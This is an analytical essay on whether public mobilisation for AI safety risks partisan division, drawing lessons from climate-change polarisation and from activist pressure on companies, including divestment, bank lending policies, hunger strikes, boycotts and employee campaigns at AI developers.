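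The political mood will be more favourable in January, when Democrats take over both houses. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the election result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, though state laws would still differ. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a presidential veto to keep any new law modest.

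If Congress waits too long, the next test of Downs's fifth stage will come in the states. Illinois's audits start in 2028, and California's register of auditors is due in 2029. By then the public may have forgotten the break-ins, and companies will have had two or three years to ask for changes.

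## Whether mobilisation divides the parties

If Democrats pass a federal AI law without Republican support in 2027, a later Republican majority could repeal it, as one did with much of the Inflation Reduction Act. Some opponents of a mass movement fear that public campaigns make repeal more likely by turning a technical problem into a partisan one. Climate change is their main example, because Republicans and Democrats once held nearly the same views on it.

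### How far apart Americans have moved

The sociologist Riley Dunlap reports in *Climate-Change Views*, an article for Gallup, that from the early 1970s to the mid-1990s Democrats were typically only about ten percentage points more likely than Republicans to want more spending on environmental protection. In 1997, 47% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016) gives slightly different figures for that year and follows the same questions to 2016. The 2026 figures in the table are from Gallup.

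| Year | Effects have begun (Democrats, Republicans) | Gap | Humans are the main cause (Democrats, Republicans) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 52%, 48% | 4 | Not asked | – |
| 2001 | 61%, 49% | 12 | 70%, 53% | 17 |
| 2008 | 76%, 42% | 34 | 72%, 40% | 32 |
| 2016 | 75%, 41% | 34 | 84%, 43% | 41 |
| 2026 | 82%, 28% | 54 | 90%, 28% | 62 |

The two parties moved in opposite directions. Some of the change may come from people switching parties, since Gallup interviews a new sample each year and Republicans who worry about the climate may stop identifying as Republicans.

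The parties also disagree about what the government should do. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans wanted more federal climate action in a March 2026 Pew survey, and that the gap has been at least 51 points throughout the decade Pew has asked the question.

The gap between the parties over the cause of climate change is wider among people with more education. Pew Research Center's *Americans on what causes climate change* (2026) reports that 90% of Democrats with a postgraduate degree blame human activity for warming, compared with 63% of those who didn't go beyond high school. Among Republicans the share is about one in five at every level of education. McCright and Dunlap (2011), in *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views*, found a similar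 pattern in polls from 2001 to 2010. Age makes more difference than education among Republicans. About four in ten of those under 30 blame human activity, compared with 8% of those aged 65 and over.

### Who divided them?

In his report on why environmentalism became partisan, Jeffrey Heninger argues that the split was avoidable. Conservatives who wanted smaller government could evidently still support international environmental rules. President Reagan praised the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, and the Senate ratified it unanimously. Margaret Thatcher raised climate change at the UN in 1989.

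Heninger thinks environmentalists made a mistake by allying with one party. As a congressman, Al Gore had led hearings against Reagan's cuts to climate research. When he ran for vice president in 1992, groups such as the Sierra Club, which had mostly stayed out of party politics, endorsed the Democrats. The Clinton administration then lost two fights over measures that Heninger considers badly drafted.

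The first was a proposed 1993 tax on energy, measured in British thermal units (BTUs). It covered nuclear and hydroelectric power, which emit very little carbon, but exempted solar and wind. Each industry that won an exemption encouraged others to ask for one. Congress settled for a much weaker petrol tax. In 1994 Republicans won the House for the first time in 40 years, helped by their opposition to the BTU tax.

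The second fight was over the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. The Senate had already voted unanimously against any treaty that limited emissions in rich countries but not in developing ones. The administration signed such a treaty anyway but never submitted it for ratification. Surveys before and after the public debate found no change in overall support for climate action, but strong Democrats had moved towards the administration's position and strong Republicans away from it.

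Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, emphasise who spoke about the climate more than what they proposed. Party leaders usually sway their own followers, but Merkley and Stecula argue that Republicans also reacted against messages from Democratic leaders. They combined nearly 200 polls from 1986 to 2014 with a computer analysis of news coverage. Climate scepticism, including among Republicans, rose and fell with messages from party leaders, especially Democratic ones.

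That correlation does not establish that Democrats' messages caused the doubt, because Democrats talk most about the climate when they are promoting a bill, which is also when Republicans and industry attack it. Merkley and Stecula therefore also ran an experiment on 3,000 Americans, which they say gives further evidence that the messages were a cause. An experiment can show that a party label changes someone's immediate answer, but not how much of a twenty-year trend such labels explain.

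Dunlap and colleagues blame organised denial by fossil-fuel companies, conservative think tanks and sympathetic media. They argue that this campaign made scepticism normal among Republican politicians and activists, and that voters followed. *Climate Change Denial and Skepticism*, a review of the research, traces denial to conservative organisations and the energy industry in the mid-20th century, long before Gore was famous. In AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, Heninger calls these groups' choices "more blameworthy" than those of environmentalists, but he concentrates on the environmental movement because activists can control only their own decisions.

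### What the polls can and can't settle

Congress divided before the public did. Dunlap dates a noticeable gap in environmental voting in Congress to the Republican victory of 1994, and a widening gap among voters to the late 1990s. This suggests that voters followed their leaders, but all three explanations predict that, so the timing doesn't help us choose between them.

Gore's film is a better test of whether prominent Democrats drove Republicans away. Gallup polls every March, so it asked the same question a few months before and several months after *An Inconvenient Truth* opened in 2006. The share of Republicans who thought the effects of warming had begun was 45% before and 46% after, so any reaction Gore provoked was not immediate.

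The next two years tested Heninger's remedy of finding Republican allies. In 2008 the Republicans nominated John McCain, who had sponsored climate bills, and Dunlap wondered whether his nomination would change Republican voters' views on climate change. By March 2009 the share of Republicans who thought the effects of global warming had begun had fallen from 42% to 32%. Gore's "We" campaign had also planned to feature Republicans such as Newt Gingrich. These efforts show that recruiting a famous Republican isn't enough, although they may have come too late, or Obama's election may have outweighed them.

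Republicans didn't always move away when a Democratic president promoted climate action. The share who blamed human activity for climate change rose from 35% in 2015 to 43% in 2016, just after Obama's government had helped negotiate the Paris Agreement, though an unusually warm winter may explain the rise. The share then fell to 28% by 2026. Merkley and Stecula's data don't cover this later period, when Trump, the Republicans' own leader, repeatedly dismissed the problem.

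*A Review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?* suggests that a wider Republican distrust of science may also have helped make environmentalism partisan. However, Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that conservatives who followed the news more closely were more sceptical about climate change but no more sceptical about evolution. Political rhetoric explains that difference better than a general distrust of science does.

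But climate campaigners and their opponents can't have caused the whole split between the parties. *A Cooling Climate for Change* (Guber, 2013) compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found similar party divisions over other environmental problems. *US Partisan Polarization on Climate Change* (Egan and Mullin, 2023) points out that climate became a political issue just as the American parties were growing further apart in general.

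### Countries where the split is smaller

Heninger cites South Korea and France, where party politics can be bitter but environmentalism is less partisan. Tesler also compared countries and found that conservatives' views depend on how common sceptical political messages are. Having a left and a right therefore does not automatically divide a country over climate.

The critical review replies that the United States is unusual, so other countries can't show what would have happened there. Its rival theory is that fossil-fuel companies and environmentalists were both powerful and had incompatible goals, so each side was bound to ally with a party once policies threatened the companies' profits in the 1990s. South Korea fits that theory too, because it imports nearly all its oil and has few producers to protect.

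Britain is harder for the theory to explain. It is home to BP and produced large amounts of North Sea oil and gas, yet almost every MP who voted on the Climate Change Act supported it. The Conservatives' recent promise to repeal the Act shows that such agreement can end without a British equivalent of Al Gore or the Kyoto debate.

There is fairly good evidence that political leaders divided the public, but much weaker evidence about which leaders mattered most. Heninger's claim that environmentalists could have prevented the split has the least support. According to the review, his report has little on what the movement itself did in the early 1990s, as opposed to what Clinton and Gore did, and doesn't show that Republicans would have accepted an offer. The review adds that it is unclear where environmentalists would have found "a Republican Al Gore".

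### What division cost

Heninger counted major US environmental laws and amendments since 1945 and found far more from the 1960s to the 1980s than afterwards. The Senate unanimously ratified four environmental treaties in the 1970s and 1980s, but never ratified four others that presidents signed between 1989 and 2001. Partisanship did somewhat less harm than the count of laws suggests, because Congress needs to create a clean air law only once, and many of the easier problems had been dealt with by 1990.

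Policy reversals are easier to attribute to party division. Clinton signed the Kyoto Protocol and George W. Bush abandoned it. Obama joined the Paris Agreement, Trump left, Biden rejoined and Trump left again. Trump's second administration has also weakened fuel-efficiency standards and limits on power-station emissions, according to Pew Research Center (2026). A company planning a power station that will run for 40 years can reasonably expect several such changes.

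A movement allied with one party can still win, but its victories depend on that party. The Inflation Reduction Act, for example, passed without Republican votes. So did the Affordable Care Act, but it survived a determined repeal attempt in 2017, when millions of people already had insurance because of it. An AI testing law would create no comparable group of beneficiaries.

The critical review gives another argument for choosing a side. It suggests that without Gore, perhaps neither party would have supported serious climate action. Gore came extremely close to winning the presidency in 2000, so on this view an alliance with Democrats was a reasonable gamble that failed. Advocates who expect powerful AI within a few years might accept a similar gamble, because a law that lasts four years could cover the period they fear most.

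### Where the parties stand on AI

The parties at first cooperated on AI. In 2024 a House task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats published 85 recommendations that all its members supported.

Two later attempts to measure opinion in Congress produced conflicting results. In one, Newsweek scored every sitting member from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster), based on votes and public statements. The party averages were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security, but on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

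NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* found a much wider division. The journalist Anusha Mathur had enough material to classify 256 members. Among them, nearly 70% of Republicans were generally positive about AI and nearly 60% of Democrats were generally critical, while fewer than 15% in each party took the opposite view.

The methods explain some of the difference. Mathur gave each member a single label, so a Republican who wanted faster permits for AI infrastructure could count as positive about AI as a whole. Newsweek scored that subject separately. Mathur left out members who had said little, and they may be the least partisan. Her labels also weren't very stable. She moved a dozen Democrats from "critical" to "mixed" after members or their staff objected, which suggests that many Democrats don't want theirs to be known as the party against AI.

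For catastrophic risk the division looks smaller still. *What Washington Says About AGI* used one AI model to collect members' statements and another to score them. Only about 20 members seemed to take artificial general intelligence seriously, and they came from both parties. The members most worried about extinction were mostly Democrats, although the writer admits that the plot "looks mostly like noise". A reader added that politicians can say they are concerned about a problem and still vote against every bill that addresses it.

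Republicans also disagree among themselves. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley is betting that concerns about children's safety, jobs and rising costs will turn his party against the technology companies. Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) reports that Republicans in Congress openly disagreed about AI's impact on voters and children in March 2026, a week after Trump's proposals for a national law.

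Voters are less divided than Congress on most poll questions about AI, and more than half of Republicans say AI is developing too fast. The wording may matter, though. When Gallup asked in March 2026 about the environmental impact of data centres, a majority of Democrats worried a great deal, but at most 38% of Republicans did (UPI, 2026). Yet most Republicans in November's CBS exit poll opposed having a data centre in their community. The questions differ too much for a direct comparison, but campaigners who want Republican support would probably do better to talk about effects on local communities than about the environment.

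### Why Public First's Republicans lost

Public First tried to avoid the climate movement's mistake by backing candidates from both parties, but most of the Republicans it backed lost. According to Gage, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska was the only prominent one who won.

The national swing to the Democrats may explain those losses, but the losses still show that a strategy aimed at both parties can produce allies in only one. Several Democrats in Congress now owe the network something, but very few Republicans do. Ricketts isn't an ideal ally on catastrophic risk either, since *What Washington Says About AGI* classes him as worried only about losing an AI race to China.

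Public First might have avoided this by supporting Republicans in primaries for safe seats, where a national swing to the Democrats wouldn't have mattered. That would have meant persuading Republican primary voters, who punished members of Congress in 2010 for supporting climate bills.

Gage says the populist committees, by contrast, aim to make Democrats the party that stands up to the AI industry, and nearly all their targets in November were Republicans. Their strategy is close to the alliance Heninger regrets. If it succeeds, a Republican who supports testing rules may seem to be helping the Democrats.

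### Heninger's advice and the data-centre fights

In 2024, Heninger thought AI safety resembled climate change in the 1980s, when most people hadn't yet formed an opinion. He advised AI campaigners to find allies in both parties and to keep looking for them even after the parties begin to split. He also advised them to avoid proposing flawed laws, stay out of unrelated controversies, and look for local issues, because local politics is less partisan and national leaders often haven't told voters what to think about those issues.

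The 2025 campaign against the moratorium on state AI laws followed the first part of this advice, with Steve Bannon and Democratic senators on the same side. October's walkout did not follow the advice about unrelated controversies. Its partners included the Sunrise Movement and the Women's March, which many Republicans would associate with the left, whatever they thought about AI.

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's bill to halt data-centre construction is poorly targeted, like the BTU tax, which fell on energy when the problem was carbon. The bill would stop construction, but the danger lies in what some models can do. If Congress votes it down, opponents could treat the result as a rejection of AI safety in general.

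Data centres are the best test of Heninger's advice about local issues, and so far he is half right. Local votes went heavily against developers in both Republican and Democratic areas. Many Republican voters opposed data centres even though leaders of both parties had given them strong partisan reasons to support them. Trump wrote that communities should refuse data centres only if they wanted to be "backwards and poor", while Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres, according to Newsweek. If voters just followed their own leaders and rejected the other party's positions, most Republicans would now support data centres.

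They may have resisted because they could judge for themselves. A resident can read her electricity bill and hear a data centre's cooling fans, but she can't check whether an AI model might help someone build a biological weapon, so she has more reason to rely on her party on that question. Agreement between neighbours about a data centre may therefore do little to protect AI safety from partisanship.

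Heninger's advice has worked less well in Congress, where data centres divide the parties more than any other AI subject in Newsweek's scorecard. Members vote on national energy policy, respond to the president and raise money from national donors, so an issue can be partisan in Washington while remaining local in Ohio. Climate was similar in the mid-1990s, when Congress had divided by party but voters mostly hadn't. Republican voters may follow their representatives again, or representatives who saw colleagues lose in November may follow their voters. Repeated polls on local data centres in 2027, when Democrats control Congress and Trump is still president, should give an early indication of which is happening.

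## Whether public pressure changes companies

Campaigners who can't get a law through a divided Congress can pressure companies directly. Climate groups have done this for years, and researchers have studied the results using share prices, bank loans and emissions records.

| Source of pressure | What a company could lose |
|---|---|
| Customers | Sales and the value of its brand |
| Employees | Skilled staff who are expensive to replace |
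| Investors | Share value, and directors could lose their jobs |
| Lenders and insurers | The loans and cover it needs for new projects |
| Courts | Damages, or the freedom to run its business as it likes |
| Governments considering new rules | Profits from whatever a law might restrict |

Different pressures on a company often work together. An investor may sell oil shares because she expects a new law, which makes it hard to tell whether an executive was responding to investors or to the expected law.

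Customers have little power over an oil company, because a driver who avoids one brand will usually buy petrol from another. Employees may have more power over their employers. In September 2019, the day before some of its staff planned to join a climate walkout, Amazon promised to become carbon neutral by 2040. The staff group called the pledge a win but wanted zero emissions by 2030, according to SouthGATV's *Employees and investors are forcing companies to act on climate change*. The timing suggests that employees influenced the announcement, but Amazon's total emissions were higher in 2024 than in 2019.

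A court can order a company to change, though the order may not last. In 2021 a Dutch court ordered Shell to cut its net emissions by 45% by 2030. An appeals court overturned that target in 2024 but agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions.

### Share prices and the climate strikes

The first Global Climate Strike, on 15 March 2019, drew more than 1.4 million people in over 2,000 cities. Ramelli, Ossola and Rancan (2021), in *Stock price effects of climate activism*, tested whether investors in European companies reacted. They used 2018 prices to estimate how each company's shares normally moved with the market, and treated any other movement in the five trading days around the strike as an abnormal return. Among about 1,800 companies, abnormal returns were 0.4 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in a company's emissions relative to its market value.

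The strike is a fairly good test because teenagers own few shares and the turnout surprised investors. Ramelli and colleagues also looked for other major climate news that week and found none. Over the next month, analysts lowered their 2021 earnings forecasts for high-carbon companies but not their forecasts for earlier years, perhaps because they expected tougher regulation to take time.

A 0.4% fall takes $40 million off the value of a $10 billion company. Share prices often move that much in a day, so one such fall gives an executive little reason to change strategy. *Mutual fund investor response to climate activism* found that American savers reacted too, putting more money into low-carbon funds than high-carbon funds during the month of the strike and the two months after it.

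Santi and Torsin (2026) studied emissions instead of share prices in *Climate strikes and corporate emissions*. They mapped 1,111 American protests from the September 2019 strikes and compared 192 companies headquartered within five kilometres of a protest to 387 companies headquartered farther away. In the following years, direct emissions relative to revenue fell by about 12% more at the nearby companies, with no measurable loss of profit. The effect was larger near protests with bigger crowds.

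That is more than most climate protest studies have found, but the cuts came mostly from industries with low emissions. They added up to about 5.3 million tons of carbon dioxide over several years, less than one large coal power station can emit in a year. The pandemic began six months after the strikes and may have affected companies based in city centres differently. The study also covers only companies that reported their emissions, and reporting was largely voluntary.

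### Selling shares and refusing loans

Divestment campaigns ask universities, churches and pension funds to sell their shares in fossil-fuel companies. The number of institutions that had pledged to do so grew from 181 in 2014 to 1,591 in 2023. But when a university sells its Exxon shares, another investor buys them, so the sale takes no money from Exxon. It can hurt Exxon only indirectly, for example by lowering the share price, which raises the company's *cost of capital*, the return it must offer investors to fund new projects.

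Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, calculated how much divestment raises a company's cost of capital. The effect depends on how much wealth the divesting investors hold, what share of companies they avoid, and how closely those companies' shares move with other shares. Socially conscious investors hold less than 2% of American stock market wealth, and the shares they avoid behave much like the ones they keep, so other investors will buy the avoided shares at a tiny discount. The cost of capital rises by 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points, so a company that had to offer investors 8% would now have to offer 8.0044%. They estimate that investors holding over 80% of the market would have to divest to have a significant effect, and they advise concerned investors to keep their shares and vote.

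Becht, Pajuste and Toniolo (2023), in *Voice Through Divestment*, argue that a divestment pledge works as a public statement. Their main example is Ireland, whose parliament voted to make a state investment fund sell its fossil-fuel shares. The fund held about €1.5 million of shares in Exxon, a company worth $354 billion. Yet shares in the 40 American companies with the largest coal, oil and gas reserves returned 3.4 and 4.1 percentage points less than expected in the weeks around two Irish votes, and the fund owned shares in only 16 of them. Becht and colleagues think investors saw the votes as a sign that governments would regulate carbon more strictly.

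The Irish example is weaker than it looks because the calculation adjusted for the world stock market but not for the price of oil, which fell by almost 7% the day before the second vote. The wider results are more modest and more believable. Around the 25 days when divestment pledges spread most widely on Twitter, the American companies that campaigners had targeted lost about 0.9% over three days. Other heavy emitters, such as cement makers, lost 0.2%, although campaigners hadn't targeted them.

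Banks can hurt a company more than shareholders can, because the company can't always replace a loan. In *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, Green and Vallee (2024) studied banks that had provided about 60% of the coal industry's debt financing before promising to limit or stop lending to it. Coal companies that had relied on banks with strict policies borrowed less, by about 20% a year for each standard deviation of exposure, and found few other lenders. Their power stations were also more likely to close. The published paper put the total saving at 0.62 gigatons of greenhouse gases, down from one gigaton in an early draft. That is more than a hundred times the saving that Santi and Torsin attribute to the strikes.

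This tactic works unusually well on coal because mines and power stations need large loans and many banks withdrew at around the same time. Oil may respond differently. Cordt, Daubanes and Ma simulated American and Canadian oil projects and found that a modest rise in the cost of capital would increase production, because companies would favour projects that pay back quickly.

### Did climate pledges lead to cuts?

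Companies have often responded to public pressure by setting emissions targets. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, tracked 1,041 companies whose targets ended in 2020. Of these, 61% met their targets, 9% missed them, and 31% stopped mentioning them without reporting a result. Some companies in the last group had replaced the old target with a more ambitious one, but among those whose emissions figures Jiang and colleagues could check, 63% would have missed the original.

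A success rate of 61% doesn't show that targets caused the cuts, because a company may promise only what it already expects to do. Success was most common in industries such as health care and finance, and least common in energy and materials, where most of the difficult cuts are.

Announcing a target improved a company's environmental ratings and press coverage, but missing it had no detectable effect on ratings, share prices or shareholder proposals. Journalists covered only three of the 88 failures, all of which the companies had admitted in their own reports. Two of the three companies, Kraft Heinz and FedEx, had abnormal returns of about –6% and –4% in the days around articles with the failure in the headline. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that campaigners could make missing a target more damaging to companies by checking whether they met it.

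### The end of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The UN-backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in 2021. Its members promised to bring the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050 and to set targets for 2030 or sooner. TerraDaily reports that the alliance had nearly 150 members at its peak. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, six major American banks left, including JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs, and Canadian and Japanese banks followed. In October 2025 the remaining members voted to close the alliance.

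Politics was one reason banks left the UN-backed net-zero banking alliance. Some American lawmakers alleged that membership broke competition law, according to Reuters' *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Researchers who interviewed more than 80 executives and activists give politics less weight. They write in Currency's *Banks retreat from climate change commitments* that the alliance never made much business sense and that banks "didn't need much of a push".

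The alliance may have had little effect while it existed. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) used European Central Bank loan records to compare members with other banks. Members didn't cut lending to the polluting industries they had named as priorities any more than other banks did, and the estimates rule out a difference of more than 2.6%. They also didn't increase their funding of renewable power projects, and their borrowers were no more likely to set climate targets or cut emissions. Joining did improve a bank's environmental rating.

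So the collapse of the alliance probably raised emissions very little, but it removed a public standard that campaigners could hold banks to. Some banks have since replaced words such as "commitment" with "ambition", according to Transition Pathway Initiative's *Global banks stall on climate action despite net zero promises, report finds*.

### BP's changing targets

In 2020 BP promised to cut its oil and gas output by 40% by 2030. It lowered the target to 25% in 2023 and dropped it in February 2025, according to World Energy Data's *BP drops climate targets in pivot back to oil and gas*. BP now plans to produce about as much in 2030 as it did in 2024, or more. It also cut planned spending on low-carbon businesses by more than $5 billion a year. Murray Auchincloss, then chief executive, told investors that "we went too far, too fast", according to AFP's *BP ditches climate targets in pivot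 back to oil and gas* (2025).

Investors had demanded much of this. According to Norman (2026), in *BP braces for hit of up to $4.5bn in pivot from green*, the hedge fund Elliott Management built a stake of more than 5% in BP and pressed it to abandon its green commitments and spend more on fossil fuels. Green businesses had also lost BP money. In October 2026, BP expected to reduce the stated value of its assets by another $3 billion to $4.5 billion, mostly in low-carbon energy. Its new chief executive, Meg O'Neill, is due to present her strategy in December.

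BP kept its target for emissions from its own operations. It had aimed for a 20% cut by 2025, reported a 38% cut, and now aims for 45–50% by 2030, according to the Energy Institute. This target leaves out the emissions from burning the oil and gas BP sells, so it doesn't stop BP from selling more.

Shareholders also stopped BP from dropping two climate disclosure requirements. Resolutions from 2015 and 2019 require the company to publish climate information, including how its strategy fits the Paris Agreement. In April 2026, BP asked shareholders to cancel the resolutions, which required 75% of the vote. More than half voted against, according to ESG Today's *bp Shareholders Defeat Resolution Aimed at Reducing Climate Disclosures*. The resolutions still bind BP because they are part of its constitution, according to the company's note to shareholders, which the investor network PRI reproduces.

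The output target had no such protection, so managers could drop it when it became expensive. The commitments that survived were either cheap to keep or legally hard to cancel. The resolutions may have survived partly because they require BP to publish information, not to leave any oil in the ground. The coal policies are the best example of a promise that cost the other side something. Green and Vallee think such promises work when they are precise, easy to check, and aimed at an industry that can't find money elsewhere.

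### Hunger strikes and a boycott of ChatGPT

In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco and asked the company to stop pursuing ever more powerful AI. Michael Trazzi began one outside Google DeepMind in London, where Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi and Sheremet wanted Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop releasing frontier models if the other leading companies did too. Trazzi told the publication Transformer that a one-day protest doesn't put pressure on a company, but that "coming every day" and "actually being annoying" work.

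Only a handful of people joined the hunger strike, including some in India. Trazzi stopped after a week and Reichstadter after about a month. Neither company agreed to the demands. A year later Amodei and other executives called for slower development, but that summer's break-ins are a more likely cause than the hunger strike.

A boycott called QuitGPT reached many more people. In early 2026 it asked people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, at first because of a political donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It grew quickly after OpenAI replaced Anthropic as the supplier of AI for the US military's classified systems. Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The organisers said more than a million people had joined.

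OpenAI kept its contract, but within days it added wording against surveillance of Americans, and Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI's employees and the press were criticising the company that same week, so it is unclear how much the boycott contributed to the change. The organisers' total counts people who said they had joined, and only OpenAI knows how many paying customers left.

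A successful boycott may still do little about catastrophic risk. Many people who left ChatGPT moved to Anthropic's Claude, which helped one frontier developer at the expense of another. Even at the London march that week, the protesters Transformer asked about the military contract hadn't been following the story.

### What AI employees have won

Employees have had more success. In 2018 about 4,000 people at Google signed a letter asking it to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to develop AI for weapons. In 2024 about 200 Google DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts, but Google didn't. It dropped its promise on weapons in February 2025, citing global competition over AI.

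Google's promise lasted less than seven years. As with BP's output target, managers made the promise under pressure and could withdraw it without anyone else's consent.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked companies to let staff criticise them over safety and report concerns anonymously. OpenAI had already begun releasing former employees from agreements not to criticise it, after a journalist revealed that those who refused to sign risked losing their shares. California later passed SB 53, which gives whistleblowers some legal protection that a company can't cancel on its own.

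In the largest staff revolt, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he was back within five days. The revolt showed that staff had power over the company, but it wasn't about safety policy, and it defeated a board whose job was to put the nonprofit's mission before profit. Many employees owned shares whose value depended on OpenAI's growth. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026 avoided a direct confrontation with their employers by addressing the US government instead.

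### The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which later set up a company to raise money and kept control of it. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end that control. In April 2025, about 30 people, including former employees and Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. More than 50 Californian nonprofits and community groups asked for an investigation. Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a competitor, was already suing OpenAI.

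In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, a decision it said it made after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. The final arrangement, in October, gave the nonprofit about a quarter of the company and the power to appoint its board, and the attorneys general added safety conditions. Critics still objected that investors' profits would no longer be capped and that largely the same people sat on both boards.

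The letters won more than the boycott did, though far fewer people signed them than joined the boycott. The attorneys general had legal power over a charity's assets, so OpenAI couldn't safely ignore them. The campaign gave officials arguments and a reason to act, but it isn't clear what they would have done without it. The same tactic won't work against Google or Meta, which no charity controls.

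### A safety promise that depends on competitors

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what safeguards it requires before releasing a model. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust those requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly disclose the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

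The pressure for a looser rule came from competitors, not protest groups, and this is almost explicit in OpenAI's clause. Anthropic gave a similar reason in February 2026, when it dropped a promise not to train more powerful models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Public pressure may still have some influence over how OpenAI uses its clause, because a company that must announce a weaker standard gives critics a chance to object, though the climate targets suggest that this would work only if somebody were watching.

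### Where AI companies are exposed

Investors are a weak source of pressure on AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when the hunger strikes took place, so a pension fund couldn't sell them in protest and researchers couldn't repeat the study by Ramelli and colleagues. Google's parent company and Meta are publicly traded, but their founders hold enough votes to defeat most shareholder campaigns. A resolution like BP's would probably fail at either company without the founders' support.

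Companies face the strongest pressure from staff who are hard to replace. An oil company can replace most of its workers, but only a few thousand people have experience building the most advanced AI models, and competitors will hire them immediately. Those job offers also make resignation a weaker protest, because a researcher who moves to another frontier developer hasn't slowed AI development.

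Business customers matter more to Anthropic than to OpenAI, which earns much of its money from individual subscribers. A bank, for example, has its own regulators and lawyers, and could refuse to use a model that nobody outside the developer had tested. But buyers would probably care most about errors and leaked data, since a model that could help someone build a biological weapon may still process invoices reliably.

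Suppliers of computing power may be the nearest equivalent to the coal industry's banks. Nvidia designs most of the chips that frontier developers use, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google own many of the data centres. Developers can't easily replace any of these suppliers, and the coal policies worked because coal companies couldn't easily replace their banks. But campaigners would be asking the suppliers to turn away some of their best customers. Coal was a small part of most banks' business, whereas Nvidia earns most of its revenue from AI and the cloud companies have invested billions in the developers they supply.
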